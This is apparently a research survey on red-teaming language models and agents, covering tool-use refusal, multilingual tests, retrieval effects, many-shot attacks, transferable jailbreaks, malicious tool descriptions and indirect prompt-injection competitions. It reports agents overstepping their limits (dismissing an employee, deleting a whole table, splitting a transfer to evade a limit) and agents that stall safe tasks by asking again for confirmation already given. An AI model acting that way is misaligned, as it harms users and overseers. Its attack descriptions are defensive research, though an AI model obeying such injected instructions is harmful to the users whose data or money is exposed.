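A higher threshold would explain why resetting the signal had so little effect, because a signal strong enough to cause a refusal in chat would be too weak to cause one once the model has tools. Nobody has tested this directly by resetting the signal and measuring the threshold in the same models. Neither study shows where in training the difference arises.

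### Results on newer models

Most of these experiments use small or older open-weight models, because researchers need the weights to study their internals. The models also run without the filters and permission checks of a commercial product. The rates measured in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to what a customer of a leading model would see in 2026.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The harmful requests combined text with a picture, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. The tools let a model zoom in, label objects, read text or run code on the image.

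GPT-5.4 failed to refuse 14.6 per cent of the requests without tools and 16.8 per cent with them. The rate rose from 27.1 to 31.4 per cent for Gemini and from 20.8 to 25.5 per cent for Claude. All 11 models in the main experiment refused fewer requests with tools in all three sets, but the largest average fall in refusal was 12.6 percentage points, far smaller than the falls Rodríguez and colleagues found in most of their models.

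Takehi and colleagues also separated the effect of tools from the effect of the prompt. They gave five commercial models a short prompt and a more structured one, each with and without tools. Adding tools raised the failure rate by about 4 points under either prompt. Changing the prompt shifted the rate by half a point or less, so the wording of the instructions can't explain the increase for these models.

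What the tools return also seems to matter little. When a fake zoom tool returned the original picture, models failed to refuse 34.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.0 per cent with the real tool. Repeating the user's request and picture just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6 per cent, which suggests that the models partly lose track of the request as tool results accumulate. An operator could try this with very little effort.

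The small rises don't show that leading models are nearly as safe with tools as without, because zooming in on a photograph gives an attacker no new power and the researchers scored only what the models wrote. They didn't test whether GPT-5.4 would change a grade or send money after refusing the same request in chat. Cartagena and Teixeira did test harmful actions on fairly recent models, but had no chat version for comparison. A matched test of harmful actions on the leading models of 2026 would be more informative than another study of Llama 3.1.

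### Whether refusal is the right safeguard

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) think that training models to refuse is the wrong approach for agents. They argue that a model can learn to withhold harmful text because the harm is in the text itself, whereas the harm in an agent deleting an account depends on whether the user authorized it. An action a goes too far when the authority it exercises, auth(a), is not contained in the authority the user granted, A, and the model often can't see A.

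This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the phishing email, but here the missing fact is the user's permission. Li and Zhao also object to using refusal as a measure. Suppose an agent has to tidy one folder and could use either a tool limited to that folder or one that opens the whole account. A score that records only whether the agent refused would be the same for both choices.

Li and Zhao's most striking evidence comes from a model trained to resist prompt injection. An attacker hid an instruction to delete an account in text the model retrieved, and described the deletion as part of a routine test. The original model refused, but the trained one followed such instructions 78 per cent of the time, apparently because the text lacked the words it had learned to treat as suspicious. Li and Zhao conclude that safety training can make an agent less safe, and that nobody can build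 safe behaviour into a model's weights.

The example supports the first conclusion better than the second. The original model refused, so its weights contributed to safety in that case. Many requests in the experiments also state that the user lacks permission, like the one to fetch a patient's record without an access request, so the model has the information it needs. Nawal and colleagues also found that training models to refuse in plain text partly carried over to tool use. It reduced harmful tool calls, though many remained, and in three cases it did so without ruining the models' ability to handle benign requests.

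Li and Zhao's argument is stronger when the text gives no sign of what the user is allowed to do. They propose that separate software hold the list of permissions and check each action against it. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the authority its task requires. The check doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Someone still has to write the permissions down, and Li and Zhao accept that this is an open problem for loosely defined tasks.

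In one run of the bank experiment, the model carried out a request to move $2,000 by making two transfers of $1,000. Software that only compared each transfer with the limit would have allowed both. To enforce the ban on splitting, the software would have to track earlier transfers and recognise that the two belonged together.

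## Experiments that change the language, the surrounding text or the model

Besides adding tools, researchers can translate a harmful request, surround it with documents, add an instruction from the operator or send it to a different model, all without changing what it asks for. Few of these experiments change only one thing, so it is often hard to tell what caused an effect.

### The same requests in ten languages

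*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a multilingual test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Government AI safety bodies from Singapore, Japan, the UK and six other members of an international network ran the test together. They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, and translated all or some of them into nine other languages, including French, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu and Kiswahili. They sent the prompts to both models, and human reviewers decided whether each reply was acceptable.

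On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's (the report doesn't state which model is which). Acceptance rates were slightly lower in most languages than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English rate. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) announced the exercise in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, so both models are old by now. The results also come from a single run per language.

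The gap was larger for some kinds of harm. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. The gap was reversed for privacy, where English scored about 8 per cent below the best other language on one model and about 14 per cent below it on the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points within a category, so the choice of model could matter more than the choice of language.

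Microsoft's red team had found that both refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over well from English to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The joint test had the same result for refusals but not for jailbreaks. The two teams tested different models, and the institutes also pasted the operator's instructions and the attack into one message, which made it less clear which instructions the model should obey.

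### Translation and culture

When a model replies in another language, it may handle the language badly, or the same words may do more or less harm where people speak it. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes these two effects and recommends testing for them both separately and together. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

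The joint test includes a clear example of the first problem. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent, a model gave a nearly meaningless reply that switched into English and described an American actress. The reply revealed nothing private, but this is little evidence that the model would protect privacy if it understood the question.

The second problem arose with a prompt about T.S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land", which was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate copyright. The institute in Canada reviewed the Cantonese replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants there. Eliot died in 1965, and his Canadian copyright expired at the start of 2016, so the request was legal for those users, and the prompt would have been a bad test even if it had been translated perfectly. The Frontier Model Forum gives a more serious example,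 in which an answer about biology poses little risk in most countries but gives real help to an attacker in a country with weak controls on biological materials.

Culture also affects the wording of a refusal. Vij and colleagues found that models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a direct no can seem rude. A judge that searches for standard refusal phrases could count a polite refusal as compliance.

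The institutes compared their reviewers with a language model acting as judge. The two disagreed on 18.9 per cent of replies in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu, most often because the reply began with a warning but then gave the harmful content. These rates are as large as the gap between English and the other languages, so a team that relied on the automatic judge could report a gap that didn't exist or miss a real one.

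Attackers can also mix languages within a prompt or write one language in another's script. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can defeat filters trained mostly on text in a single language, but it gives no success rates. It also says it is unclear whether safety gets worse outside English because of the model, the filters around it or both. The forum suggests testing the model and the finished product separately to find out. Operators need to know the cause because a better filter would not fix a weakness in the model itself.

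### Adding retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds retrieved documents to a model's input, which can make its answers more accurate. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from Bloomberg, tested whether harmless documents can also make a model less safe. The researchers asked eleven models from 2023 and 2024 a set of 5,592 harmful questions, first alone and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia.

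Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe with the paragraphs. The table shows how often five of the models gave an unsafe answer.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Documents with harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

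Harmful documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but only 5.3 per cent of the searches returned such documents. As a result, 82 per cent of Llama's unsafe answers followed harmless documents. Adding documents also increased the number of risk categories in which Llama gave unsafe answers from seven to all 16.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that models sometimes used harmless information for harmful purposes. For example, one model used a document about police GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, a model added harmful details from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents.

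Like Command-R in the tool experiments, Gemma seemed safe partly because it was bad at the task. Even when the documents contained the answer, it answered only 42.5 per cent of a set of harmless questions correctly and refused 22.2 per cent.

The experiment changed the instructions as well as the documents, because the model now had to answer from the documents it was given. Part of the increase may therefore come from the new task. Similarly, instructions explained part of the fall in refusals that Rodríguez and colleagues found when models had tools.

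*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested the effects of different kinds of document separately. It gave five open-weight models 346 harmful questions, each with no documents, a document containing the answer, related documents without the answer, or unrelated documents on subjects such as gardening. The table shows the share of these questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Related, no answer | Unrelated |
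|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 26% | 75% | 9% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 41% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26% | 91% | 19% | 1% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10% | 41% | 13% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16% | 83% | 17% | 2% |

These documents also came from Wikipedia, so an attacker would not have needed to plant anything. A company that loads an ordinary encyclopedia into its product may make the model far more likely to answer dangerous questions.

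Because a correct answer can be harmless, Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three safety classifiers vote on each reply. By that measure, only Qwen gave clearly more unsafe replies when it had related documents that lacked the answer, though Phi gave slightly more. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon without documents. Given related documents, it replied that they didn't contain the information, then answered from what it had learned in training.

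This partly conflicts with the Bloomberg result, in which harmless documents made most models less safe. An and colleagues tested different, mostly newer models. They also sorted documents by harmfulness rather than by whether they helped with the question, so some of the harmless documents may have supplied useful facts, as the one about GPS trackers did.

The studies also disagree somewhat about whether a test without documents can identify the safest model. An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. That held for Phi, the safest of the five models in both settings. But Qwen was third safest without documents and the least safe when given relevant ones.

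### Length against content

Documents also make the input longer, and length could weaken safety whatever the text is about. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, using Llama and Qwen models that can read 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. They put different kinds of filler before 50 harmful requests that models refused in a short prompt. The filler included harmful questions with answers, harmless questions with answers, ordinary prose and meaningless text.

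The length of the filler mattered more than its content. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Even the dummy text often worked as well as the harmful examples or better. Packing more examples into the same length made little difference to the overall pattern.

With questions and answers as filler, however, attacks tended to succeed at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, become less effective as the filler grew, and then recover near the maximum length. A red team that tests only one length could therefore happen to choose the one at which the model looks safest.

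The main experiments also began with a hostile instruction designed to weaken the model's refusals. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was near its maximum length. The study is therefore good evidence that longer prompts help someone who is already attacking a model, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary long document makes an ordinary assistant unsafe.

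Training may also help explain why the content of the examples matters. Before its final training as an assistant, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples and resisted harmless ones. After that training, it resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Developers may have taught the model to recognise one known attack without teaching it to refuse reliably in long prompts.

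Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that unrelated documents made all five of their models safer. This result is compatible with the previous one, even though it seems to be the opposite. A model that receives documents about gardening can reply that they don't contain the answer, as many of the safe replies did. Such a reply shows that the model couldn't find the information, not that it was unwilling to give it. Dummy text gives a model no reason to reply this way. The tests also differ in length, since a few Wikipedia articles are much shorter than a novel. Neither test alone is good evidence about a product that reads whole case files.

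### A safety instruction from the operator

An operator concerned about these effects can add a safety instruction to the system prompt. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of such an instruction. They built simulated agents for personnel management and for running computer systems, and gave them 144 scenarios. In 120 of these, the agent should have paused because it lacked a required detail, couldn't confirm the state of the system or didn't have the user's approval. In the other 24, the user had supplied whatever was missing, and the agent should have gone ahead.

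| Model | Risky scenarios stopped, no instruction | Risky scenarios stopped, safety instruction | Safe tasks completed (of 24), no instruction | Safe tasks completed (of 24), safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 83% | 19 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% | 78% | 17 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 63% | 22 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 76% | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 76% | 7 | 2 |
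| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 82% | 11 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 78% | 13 | 16 |

The instruction made all seven models safer, though Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped only two more risky scenarios. Its effect on usefulness varied far more. GPT-4o became almost useless, and the two Claude models, which had already completed few of the safe tasks, completed even fewer. They kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. For each of the other four models, the number of completed tasks changed by two to four, which is too small a change to show whether the instruction made them more or less useful.

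If a test counted only the risky scenarios, GPT-4o would appear to improve the most with the instruction. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, safety reminders nearly eliminated Gemma's unsafe tool calls. Those reminders also need to be tested in scenarios without risk, because an operator will probably remove an instruction that stops the agent from doing its job.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian then tried separate software that checked each tool call before it ran. The software looked for missing details, confirmed the state of the system and used a second model to judge whether the user had approved the action. Agents with this software stopped 88 to 91 per cent of risky scenarios and completed 18 to 22 of the 24 safe tasks. Results also varied much less between models, as one would expect if the software was now making many of the decisions. But the scenarios were variations on only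 24 originals, and none involved an attacker trying to fool the second model.

### Harms that general lists leave out

The risky scenarios in that study would pass most tests for harmful content. In one example from Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, a manager tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus, without saying which Sarah, how much or why. The request is legal and polite, but an agent that guesses may pay the wrong person.

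They also cite two failures that Microsoft's red team described. In one, a personnel agent dismissed an employee when the user had asked only for advice on dealing with poor performance. In the other, an agent deleted a whole database table when asked to delete one record. A list of violent crimes and hate speech would not lead testers to either failure, but someone who works in personnel or runs databases would probably think of both quite quickly.

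General tests can also leave out professional subjects because responses on them are hard to judge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded legal and medical advice from their benchmark, partly because what counts as harmful in these fields depends so much on context. An and colleagues included the unauthorised practice of law as a category, and it was one of Llama-3-8B's weakest areas even without documents. But they acknowledge that answering a legal question may not be a violation if the product's documents are legal statutes.

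Omitting these subjects makes a benchmark cleaner but leaves out cases where the deployment matters most. A law firm or hospital can't learn from the score whether an assistant gives dangerous advice in its field. To find out, it would have to write its own scenarios with people who work in the field, and include matched safe ones so that an assistant can't score well by refusing everything.

### Attacks made for another model

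If an attack works on many models, a red team can build it once and reuse it. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to compute strings of odd-looking text that made a model comply with harmful requests, and reported that the strings also worked on commercial models. Meade and colleagues tested such strings on a wider range of open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) and found that they transferred inconsistently.

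"Universal" can also describe a jailbreak that works for almost any harmful request on one system, whether or not it works on others. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found such jailbreaks for every system it had tested, although its experts took much longer to find them for some newer models. This doesn't mean that any single jailbreak works on all of those systems.

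Computed attack strings can fail even when the model stays the same. An and colleagues built such strings against Llama-3-8B in plain chat, where they often succeeded. Most failed when the researchers added retrieved documents, although the same documents made plain harmful questions more likely to work. Strings built with the documents in place did better, but they still lost some of their effect because adding them to the question changed which documents the search returned. A red team that tried only its old jailbreaks on a new product that retrieves documents might wrongly conclude that the documents had made it safer.

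Readable attacks seem to transfer better. An and colleagues compared two methods and saw slightly better transfer from the one that produces readable text. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence with an attack written entirely in ordinary language. The attacker publishes a tool whose name and description make an agent likely to choose it and pass it the user's private text. Jia and colleagues trained a language model to write these descriptions, with an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen-3-8B as the practice target.

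On that model, the agent chose the malicious tool 92 per cent of the time when the attack targeted the user's prompt. On six other models, including four from OpenAI, it did so 60 to 82 per cent of the time. When an agent chose the tool, it usually handed over the prompt almost word for word. Switching to unfamiliar tasks or a different dataset lowered the rate less, to between 82 and 87 per cent.

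These rates assume that the victim has already installed the tool, so they don't measure how often people would install it. They also come mainly from simulated agents with a few legitimate tools. Jia and colleagues tried a related attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. That test used a different model, product and attack, and offered the agent 20 tools, so it is unclear whether the rate was lower because the product protected the user or because the malicious tool had more competition.

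Newer models were not reliably safer. The agent chose the malicious tool 71 per cent of the time with GPT-5.1, compared with 60 per cent with the older GPT-4.1. Jia and colleagues suggest that better models may follow a tool's description more faithfully. Bullwinkel and colleagues make a similar point, that skill at following instructions can be a weakness.

Training can still help. Two versions of Llama-3-8B that researchers had trained to resist prompt injection chose the malicious tool at most 10 per cent of the time, compared with 34 to 67 per cent for the original. Jia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the trained models being worse at using tools. But those models picked the correct tool in 15 and 17 per cent of harmless tasks, against 18 per cent for the original, so the loss of skill looks too small to explain the drop. Because the original was itself so poor at using tools,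 a better model might behave differently.

### Which weaknesses travel

Attacks seem to transfer best between models when they exploit something that developers train every model to do. Most assistants learn to use the documents they receive and to choose a tool whose description fits the task. An attack that relies on those behaviors can work on models from several companies, as ContextLeak did. A computed string relies on quirks of one model's weights and sometimes on the exact text around it, so changing the model or adding a document can make it fail. GPT-Red's attacks fall in between, since they did not always work on other models.

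In the joint test, models also warned the user and then answered anyway in many languages. Weaknesses that depend on a particular law or profession transfer least to other settings, because the same reply may be harmless there.

If the owner of the office assistant replaces its model, old attacks written in ordinary language are therefore worth rerunning first. If computed strings stop working, that is poor evidence that the new model is safer, and the owner would need to compute new ones for it. Adding a document search or a new language calls for testing with plain harmful requests as well as jailbreaks, since the Bloomberg experiment found that one can succeed more often while the other succeeds less often.

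## Public exercises, product tests and incidents

Researchers prepare most translated prompts and computed strings in advance, but in a public exercise hundreds of strangers keep changing an attack until it works. In a product test, outsiders examine an application that customers already use. Both are closer to real use than most experiments, but the organisers' rules can greatly affect the results.

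### DEF CON in 2023

In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models over two and a half days at the DEF CON hacker conference. In a White House post, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called the event the first public assessment of its kind. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

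The participants held over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to the organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. They tried to elicit political misinformation, demographic bias, security breaches and claims by a chatbot to be sentient, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses*. They exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the chatbots, an average of about ten per conversation. Most of the dataset makers and users whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had tested only single messages, so the event covered multi-message attacks that their work largely missed.

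The exercise was less suited to comparing models. Eight models and 21 topics make 168 combinations, so an even spread would have given each about 100 conversations. A success rate based on 100 conversations can be off by up to ten percentage points, which is too much to rank similar models. CyberScoop reported that the event revealed wide gaps in the models' safety systems, which an exercise of this size can establish without precise rates. All eight models are now long out of date. The following year's event asked participants to find major flaws in a model instead of one-off jailbreaks, as a winner recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

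### Singapore's two challenges

Testers can easily overlook an insult from a culture they don't know. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tried to avoid this in a challenge it held in November and December 2024. IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence recruited people from across the region because, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, no single party can test across so many languages.

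More than 350 participants from nine countries looked for stereotypes in four models, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA published the results in February 2025. Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* reports that the models gave racially and culturally offensive answers in English and in eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay. The participants also tested for bias about age, gender and social class.

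Local testers could recognise stereotypes that a list written in the US would probably omit. But they were trying to provoke offensive answers, so the number they got doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would receive one.

For its next challenge, IMDA had over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries try to make applications leak data instead, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). According to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, participants often got past the safeguards by exploiting the applications' helpfulness, and the weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages than in English.

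The government institutes' joint test had found the reverse for privacy, where English scored worst or close to it. But the institutes sent fixed prompts to two models on their own, whereas the people in Singapore could adapt their attacks to applications that had their own data and safeguards. If those safeguards worked mainly in English, the applications could be weaker in Malay even though the underlying models were not. Testing the same models with the safeguards switched off would show whether this explains the different results.

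### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a much larger competition with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 invented deployments of agents built on 22 models. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break the agents' rules, and over 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every deployment.

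Participants could attack an agent directly in chat or hide instructions in something it read, such as a log file. The table shows the average success rate for each route, as a percentage of user sessions.

| Attacker's goal | Direct attack | Hidden in material the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
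| All scenarios | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Hidden instructions worked nearly five times as often overall as attacks made by chatting with the model. Some of the difference may come from the scenarios, since the organisers designed some of them around particular routes of attack. The result still matters to the owner of the office assistant, because a stranger would attack it through hidden instructions rather than by chatting with it.

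In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its system prompt told it never to look up anyone but the current user, but the lookup tool accepted any patient's number, so only the model protected the other 99 patients' records. A hospital could prevent this attack with any model by having the software take the patient's number from the login. The competition is good evidence that no model tested could enforce such rules reliably by itself, but it doesn't show how well a properly designed product would resist attacks.

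In late 2025, Gray Swan held a successor that dealt only with hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In the 41 scenarios, agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

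In most scenarios, an attack now had to both do harm and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The employee would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline. An operator who relies on user complaints would be slow to discover such an attack.

Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks used a fake control panel and a claim that the agent was in a simulation.

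Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. The sample of 44 is small, and participants may have developed some of those attacks on other models first. Even so, a red team with little time should first try the attacks that succeeded against the strongest model.

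The most effective attack method varied with the type of task. When Dziemian and colleagues ranked methods separately for tool use, coding and computer use, only one method made the top three in more than one category. An operator who turns a shopping assistant into a coding assistant therefore can't assume that the earlier tests cover the attacks most likely to work on it now.

### How rules and prizes shape the results

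The first competition had a prize fund of $171,800 and paid participants for their total number of successes as well as for being fast or first. Under such rules, someone who finds a working attack can earn more by reusing it than by looking for a different weakness. The organisers of the successor competition removed only exact duplicates, so changing a single word made an old attack count as new. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks, and in four of them a single person had contributed every attack.

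The number of successes is therefore a poor measure of how many weaknesses a model has. Open-ended search needs different incentives, such as a prize for the first example of each kind of failure. The 2025 competition partly addressed this by offering prizes for the first success against a target.

When a model enters a competition can also affect how vulnerable it appears. OpenAI's o3 joined the first competition late, when participants had already learned what worked on the other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. In the successor competition, the organisers hid the models' names and made the default choice of model effectively random, so famous models were less likely to attract extra attacks.

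The requirement to hide the harm greatly reduced the measured success rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its final reply met the conditions in about 53 per cent of those cases, which gives the published success rate of 8.5 per cent. For Opus, only 23.7 per cent of harmful actions met the conditions, so its 0.5 per cent success rate implies that it took the harmful action in about 2 per cent of attempts. If the action is a bank transfer, the 2 per cent figure is more useful to the bank, because the customer loses the money whether or not the agent mentions the transfer.

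Other rules helped the attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing their instructions, and they knew which action the agent had to take. A stranger emailing the office assistant would have to guess both. The organisers also asked companies to switch off their filters and ran most models without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack. An attacker who can send several emails and learn from the replies might still succeed more often.

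Finally, an overall rate depends on the mix of scenarios. Gemini failed in 16.2 per cent of attempts in computer-use scenarios and 8.9 per cent in tool-use scenarios. Eight of the 41 scenarios involved computer use, and a larger share would have raised its average. For a company that wants an agent to sort email, the tool-use rate is more relevant than the average.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a three-week bug bounty that pays people to attack production agents, including the software that runs the model and its tools. This tests products better than attacking a simulated clerk does. A company that is helping to fund the bounty describes it as the most realistic challenge so far.

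### Attackers and ordinary users side by side

A competition has no ordinary users, so it can't show how a system affects people who aren't attacking it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included ordinary users in a pilot called ARIA. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

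NIST tested the applications in three harmless scenarios that stood in for more serious ones. In the first, an application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, as a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information. In the second, it planned meals for people with allergies and other needs. In the third, it gave travel advice, and the risk was that it would confidently state something false. Harmless subjects let NIST recruit members of the public without exposing them to disturbing material. But an application that reveals a television plot may protect medical records much better, because its developer will have worked harder on protecting them.

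Each application went through three kinds of test. In model testing, NIST sent a short list of fixed prompts, including a request for a hamburger recipe that allows for a nut allergy. Red teamers were told to break the application's rules. Field testers used the application to plan a meal or a trip, or to learn about a series, and stopped when they had what they wanted.

NIST also counted it as a violation when an application withheld information it was supposed to give. An application that refused every question about television would therefore fail. This rule avoids the flaw in tests that reward an agent for doing nothing.

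NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means the output was less valid and reliable. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task.

| Test | Travel application | Television application | Meal application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
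| Ordinary use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each application got its worst score on a different test. Anyone who used only the fixed prompts would have thought the travel application nearly faultless, and the meal application looked much better in red teaming than it did on those prompts. The fixed prompts were few and awkward, though. The meal application had only eight, including one that asked for the meat to be as raw as possible, so a couple of poor answers could account for much of its score of 6.30.

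The television application scored worst in ordinary use, but the expert annotators who read the conversations rated it about the same for ordinary use (3.58) and red teaming (3.75). The field testers' own ratings, which NIST combined into a score of 5.00, raised the total for ordinary use. These ratings aren't directly comparable with the red teamers' because field testers answered questions about things like accuracy and completeness, while red teamers answered questions about effort and relevance. Still, people who wanted to use the application were less satisfied with it than the experts' labels would suggest.

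For all three applications, the annotators' scores for red teaming and ordinary use were within half a point. People who were only planning a trip got answers almost as bad as the ones given to people trying to cause trouble. This agrees with Bullwinkel and colleagues, who argued that testers should look for failures that users run into by accident. Three example scores are too few to show how common the pattern is.

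Annotators also had trouble judging whether an application had broken its rules. Before calibration, they could not decide in 111 of the 741 cases in which they gave an answer (15 per cent), even on subjects as simple as plot spoilers. Experts judging medical or legal advice would probably disagree at least as often. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning such tests.

### Tests of real products

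The ARIA applications were built for invented tasks. In February 2025, IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot with applications that organisations had already deployed. The pilot matched 17 such organisations with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and, by the foundation's count, from ten industries.

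The testers examined the finished applications rather than the underlying models. They found more places where something could go wrong, because each application connected a model to existing data, software and working procedures. The acceptable error rate also depended on the product. A clinic, for example, can tolerate fewer mistakes than a shop whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries.

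A general benchmark cannot set that limit, so someone who knows the work has to. TechNode Global reports that the organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life. People were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. By contrast, the dataset makers and users whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had red teamed without such outside experts.

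The pilot collected practical experience and wasn't designed to measure how often products fail. Its participants also volunteered, which a company that expects embarrassing results is unlikely to do. The lessons about context are believable because they came from 17 quite different products, but they don't show how safe deployed products are on average. IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme in July 2025 (*Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026).

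### One model on different surfaces

A surface is the kind of product or interface through which a model acts, such as a web browser or a coding program. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, report separate tests for several surfaces. Together with outside tests, these results give some idea of how much a model's resistance to prompt injection depends on the surface.

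The best-known figures for Opus 4.5 come from a Gray Swan benchmark of tool use, which Anthropic lists separately from coding. An attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For the later Opus 4.6, the blog SuperAlign gives figures from Anthropic's tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* give figures for Opus 5, released in July 2026.

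| Model | Surface | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Tool use | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Opus 4.5 | Tool use | Gray Swan competition, late 2025 | 0.6% of attempts |
| Opus 4.5 | Computer use | Gray Swan competition, late 2025 | 1.1% of attempts |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Anthropic's attacker, no added safeguards | 8.0% of attacks |
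| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Anthropic's attacker, improved safeguards | 1.4% of attacks |
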